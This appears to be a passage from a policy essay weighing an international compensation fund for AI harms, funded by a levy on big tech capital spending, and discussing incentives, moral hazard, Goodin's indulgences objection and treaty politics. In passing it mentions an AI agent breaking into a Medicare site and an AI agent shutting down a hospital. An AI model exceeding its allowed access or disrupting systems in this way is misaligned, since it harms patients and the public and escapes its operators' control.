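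If a few members of an AI fund's board could block decisions, as they can on the climate fund's board, countries where AI developers are based could stop claims against their own companies. Poor countries also need a say in the rules. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If states wrote the rules together and independent experts decided the claims, developers could give evidence without having a vote. Developers might object to paying without a vote, though drivers also pay for insurance without voting on each other's claims.

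Denying liability should matter less to companies than it did to the climate fund's contributors, because a developer that pays under strict liability admits that its model caused harm but does not admit carelessness. OpenAI has already apologised to Australia without a court order. Governments could still attach the usual disclaimer of liability to their contributions. Victims who accepted a payment should keep the right to sue for the rest of their loss, and the fund could take over their claim for the part it had paid.

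### What a levy would raise

Fortune reported in October 2026 that four companies planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year. Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Much of the money is for data centres. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise:

$740 billion × 0.001 = $740 million a year

That is more than the $661 million that governments first pledged to the climate fund, and it would come in every year for as long as the companies kept spending. At that rate, it would still take 169 years to cover damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. Friedman also cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, an amount that would take more than 21,000 years to cover. In the hypothetical case of a $500 billion accident, investors would want $15 billion a year to guarantee the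 money in advance. A levy of about 2 per cent would raise that much.

Spending is easy to audit but a poor measure of risk. Amazon would pay the most, partly because its spending includes warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four, so they would pay nothing directly, although their cloud suppliers might pass on some of the cost. OpenAI's share would not have risen after its agent broke into the Medicare site. If investors lost interest in AI, the fund's income would collapse even though existing models would still be running.

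Capital spending is easier to defend as a measure of ability to pay, because a company that can invest $145 billion in a year can afford to pay victims $145 million.

### Would paying make AI safer?

A charge makes a developer more careful only if being more careful reduces the charge. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year and its models do an expected $200 million of harm. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would reduce that harm to $120 million. Under the 0.1 per cent levy, the company owes $100 million with or without the safeguard, so the levy gives it no reason to buy the safeguard. If the company instead had to pay for the expected harm, spending $30 million on the safeguard would cut its bill by $80 million.

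The harm is difficult to estimate. Friedman suggests approximating each developer's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, much as American regulators use a formula to set what banks pay for deposit insurance. But regulators have seen enough banks fail to check which warning signs mattered, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Under Friedman's measures, a developer could also reduce its share by building a smaller model, but not by testing the model more thoroughly. A formula that gave discounts for good results in independent safety tests would be better, even if the discounts were rough.

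Friedman also relies on developers to monitor each other. A company that might have to pay for a rival's catastrophe has a reason to share safety tools with it and to press for outside audits. Large American law firms already insure one another through mutual companies, even though they compete for clients. Developers would need to know a lot about each other's work, so Friedman would exempt safety agreements from competition law if necessary.

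Developers might take more risks if others shared the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after the company responsible had run out of money. The company would gain little from these payments, since its shareholders would already have lost everything. If regulators wanted to keep the company alive, perhaps because it was close to an important safety discovery, they could treat the payments as loans. This answer seems right, but a catastrophe might destroy confidence in the whole industry, leaving the other developers unable to pay as well.

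Weil's punitive damages depend on how often smaller accidents give warning of large ones. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in any one case. If 1,000 smaller accidents happened for every catastrophe, courts could charge $10 billion for each one, and the total would match the $10 trillion. If only ten happened, the total would be $100 billion, or 1 per cent of the damage, and the developer would have far too little reason to prevent the catastrophe. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if such accidents turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve AI models before release, as they do medicines.

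Several American states already take a share of punitive damages for public purposes. A law could similarly send most of Weil's extra damages to an AI fund, since victims of a near miss don't need billions of dollars for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Unlike the levy, this income would come from the developers that had proved dangerous.

### A licence to endanger

In *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), the philosopher Robert Goodin compares pollution charges to the medieval church's sale of indulgences. Sinners paid the church to reduce their punishment, and critics complained that the rich were buying permission to sin. Goodin thinks charging for pollution can similarly turn a wrong into something people may do if they can afford it. An AI developer might likewise pay its $145 million and consider itself entitled to expose everyone else to danger.

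There is some evidence that payments can have this effect. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when some day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the small fine let them treat the extra time as something they had bought. Guilt may restrain a large company less than it restrains a parent, but the company's engineers could still feel less responsible for a risk if they are told the company has paid for it.

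Compensation doesn't have to replace prohibitions, however. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance and also forbid them to drive drunk. Drivers need insurance because even legal driving injures people, and because some people break the law. States could likewise forbid developers to release a model that helps people make biological weapons and still require payments from those whose models are legal. If a developer broke the ban, its victims would need compensation as much as the victims of legal models.

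Goodin's objection is stronger when companies offer payment as an alternative to rules. In its 2024 letter to California's lawmakers, Anthropic supported "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the law should focus more on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes than on policing their precautions. That is reasonable for accidents a company can pay for, but only a rule that applies beforehand can do much good against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

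A finance ministry that received $740 million a year from AI spending would also have a reason to oppose a ban that reduced that revenue. Sending the money to an international fund, outside any national budget, would remove most of that incentive.

### Would governments agree?

A treaty that charged developers everywhere would need the United States and China to join, and each would worry about paying while the other didn't. Tran expects their rivalry to encourage secrecy and make both reluctant to accept liability for harm abroad. Both signed a declaration with 84 other countries at a summit in New Delhi, but AFP's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that it contained only voluntary initiatives. The American government has left the climate fund's board, so it is unlikely to welcome a similar fund with compulsory payments.

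Nuclear liability rules developed without every country's agreement. The Paris Convention and the 1963 Vienna Convention operated independently until the late 1980s, and China stayed outside both. An accident in a country covered by one treaty did not automatically create liability to victims in a country covered by the other. An AI fund that some countries didn't join would leave similar gaps, but it could still pay some people who would otherwise get nothing.

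Countries that buy AI could start a fund without the countries that host the developers. Suppose forty buyer countries account for $15 billion of a developer's yearly revenue. A 1 per cent charge on those sales would raise $150 million a year, and the developer would lose far more by leaving those markets than by paying. The greater danger is retaliation by the developer's host country. The United States has threatened tariffs over foreign taxes on digital services, and Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 to keep trade talks going. A charge that went to victims might be easier to defend than a general tax, but the US government could well treat them alike.

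Governments also fear slowing down useful work. A 0.1 per cent levy would add a dollar to every thousand that a company invests, which would hardly delay a new medicine, but much larger payments could. Weil argues that safety rules, combined with a law that limited reactor owners' liability, almost entirely stifled American nuclear power, although nuclear plants have proved much safer than those that burn coal or gas. If so, caution about one technology left people exposed to a more dangerous one and added to climate change. This supports charges that rise with danger over a high flat levy, because a developer of safe medical tools would pay little under them.

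### Prevention or general aid instead

Compensation comes too late to prevent harm, and $740 million a year could pay for many backup systems and security staff in hospitals. It could also fund safety research. Weil points out that developers will tend to spend too little on this research, even if they expect to pay for accidents, because competitors share the benefits, so he suggests prizes and government subsidies. The money could also pay for testing models in more languages. allAfrica cites a UN scientific panel's finding that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean.

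Prevention doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. If spending $100 million a year reduced the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250, it would pay for itself by avoiding $100 million of expected loss each year. But nobody could tell whether the spending had reduced the risk.

General aid has more certain results. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that mosquito nets save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $740 million would save 148,000 lives a year, or 74,000 if the cost doubled at such a scale. This makes it hard to justify leaving the money in a bank for decades in case an AI accident happens.

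But a hospital that an AI agent has shut down has a claim against the developer, and the developer can't settle it by buying nets for others. This supports making the developer pay when harm occurs, but it doesn't justify collecting a huge reserve beforehand. Liability and Friedman's industry guarantee would cover most of the cost after an accident, but only if the industry could still pay. Most of a levy could then go to prevention, and the fund would need ready cash mainly for its advances. A 10 per cent advance on a $5 billion accident would take $500 million, or about two-thirds of one year's levy.
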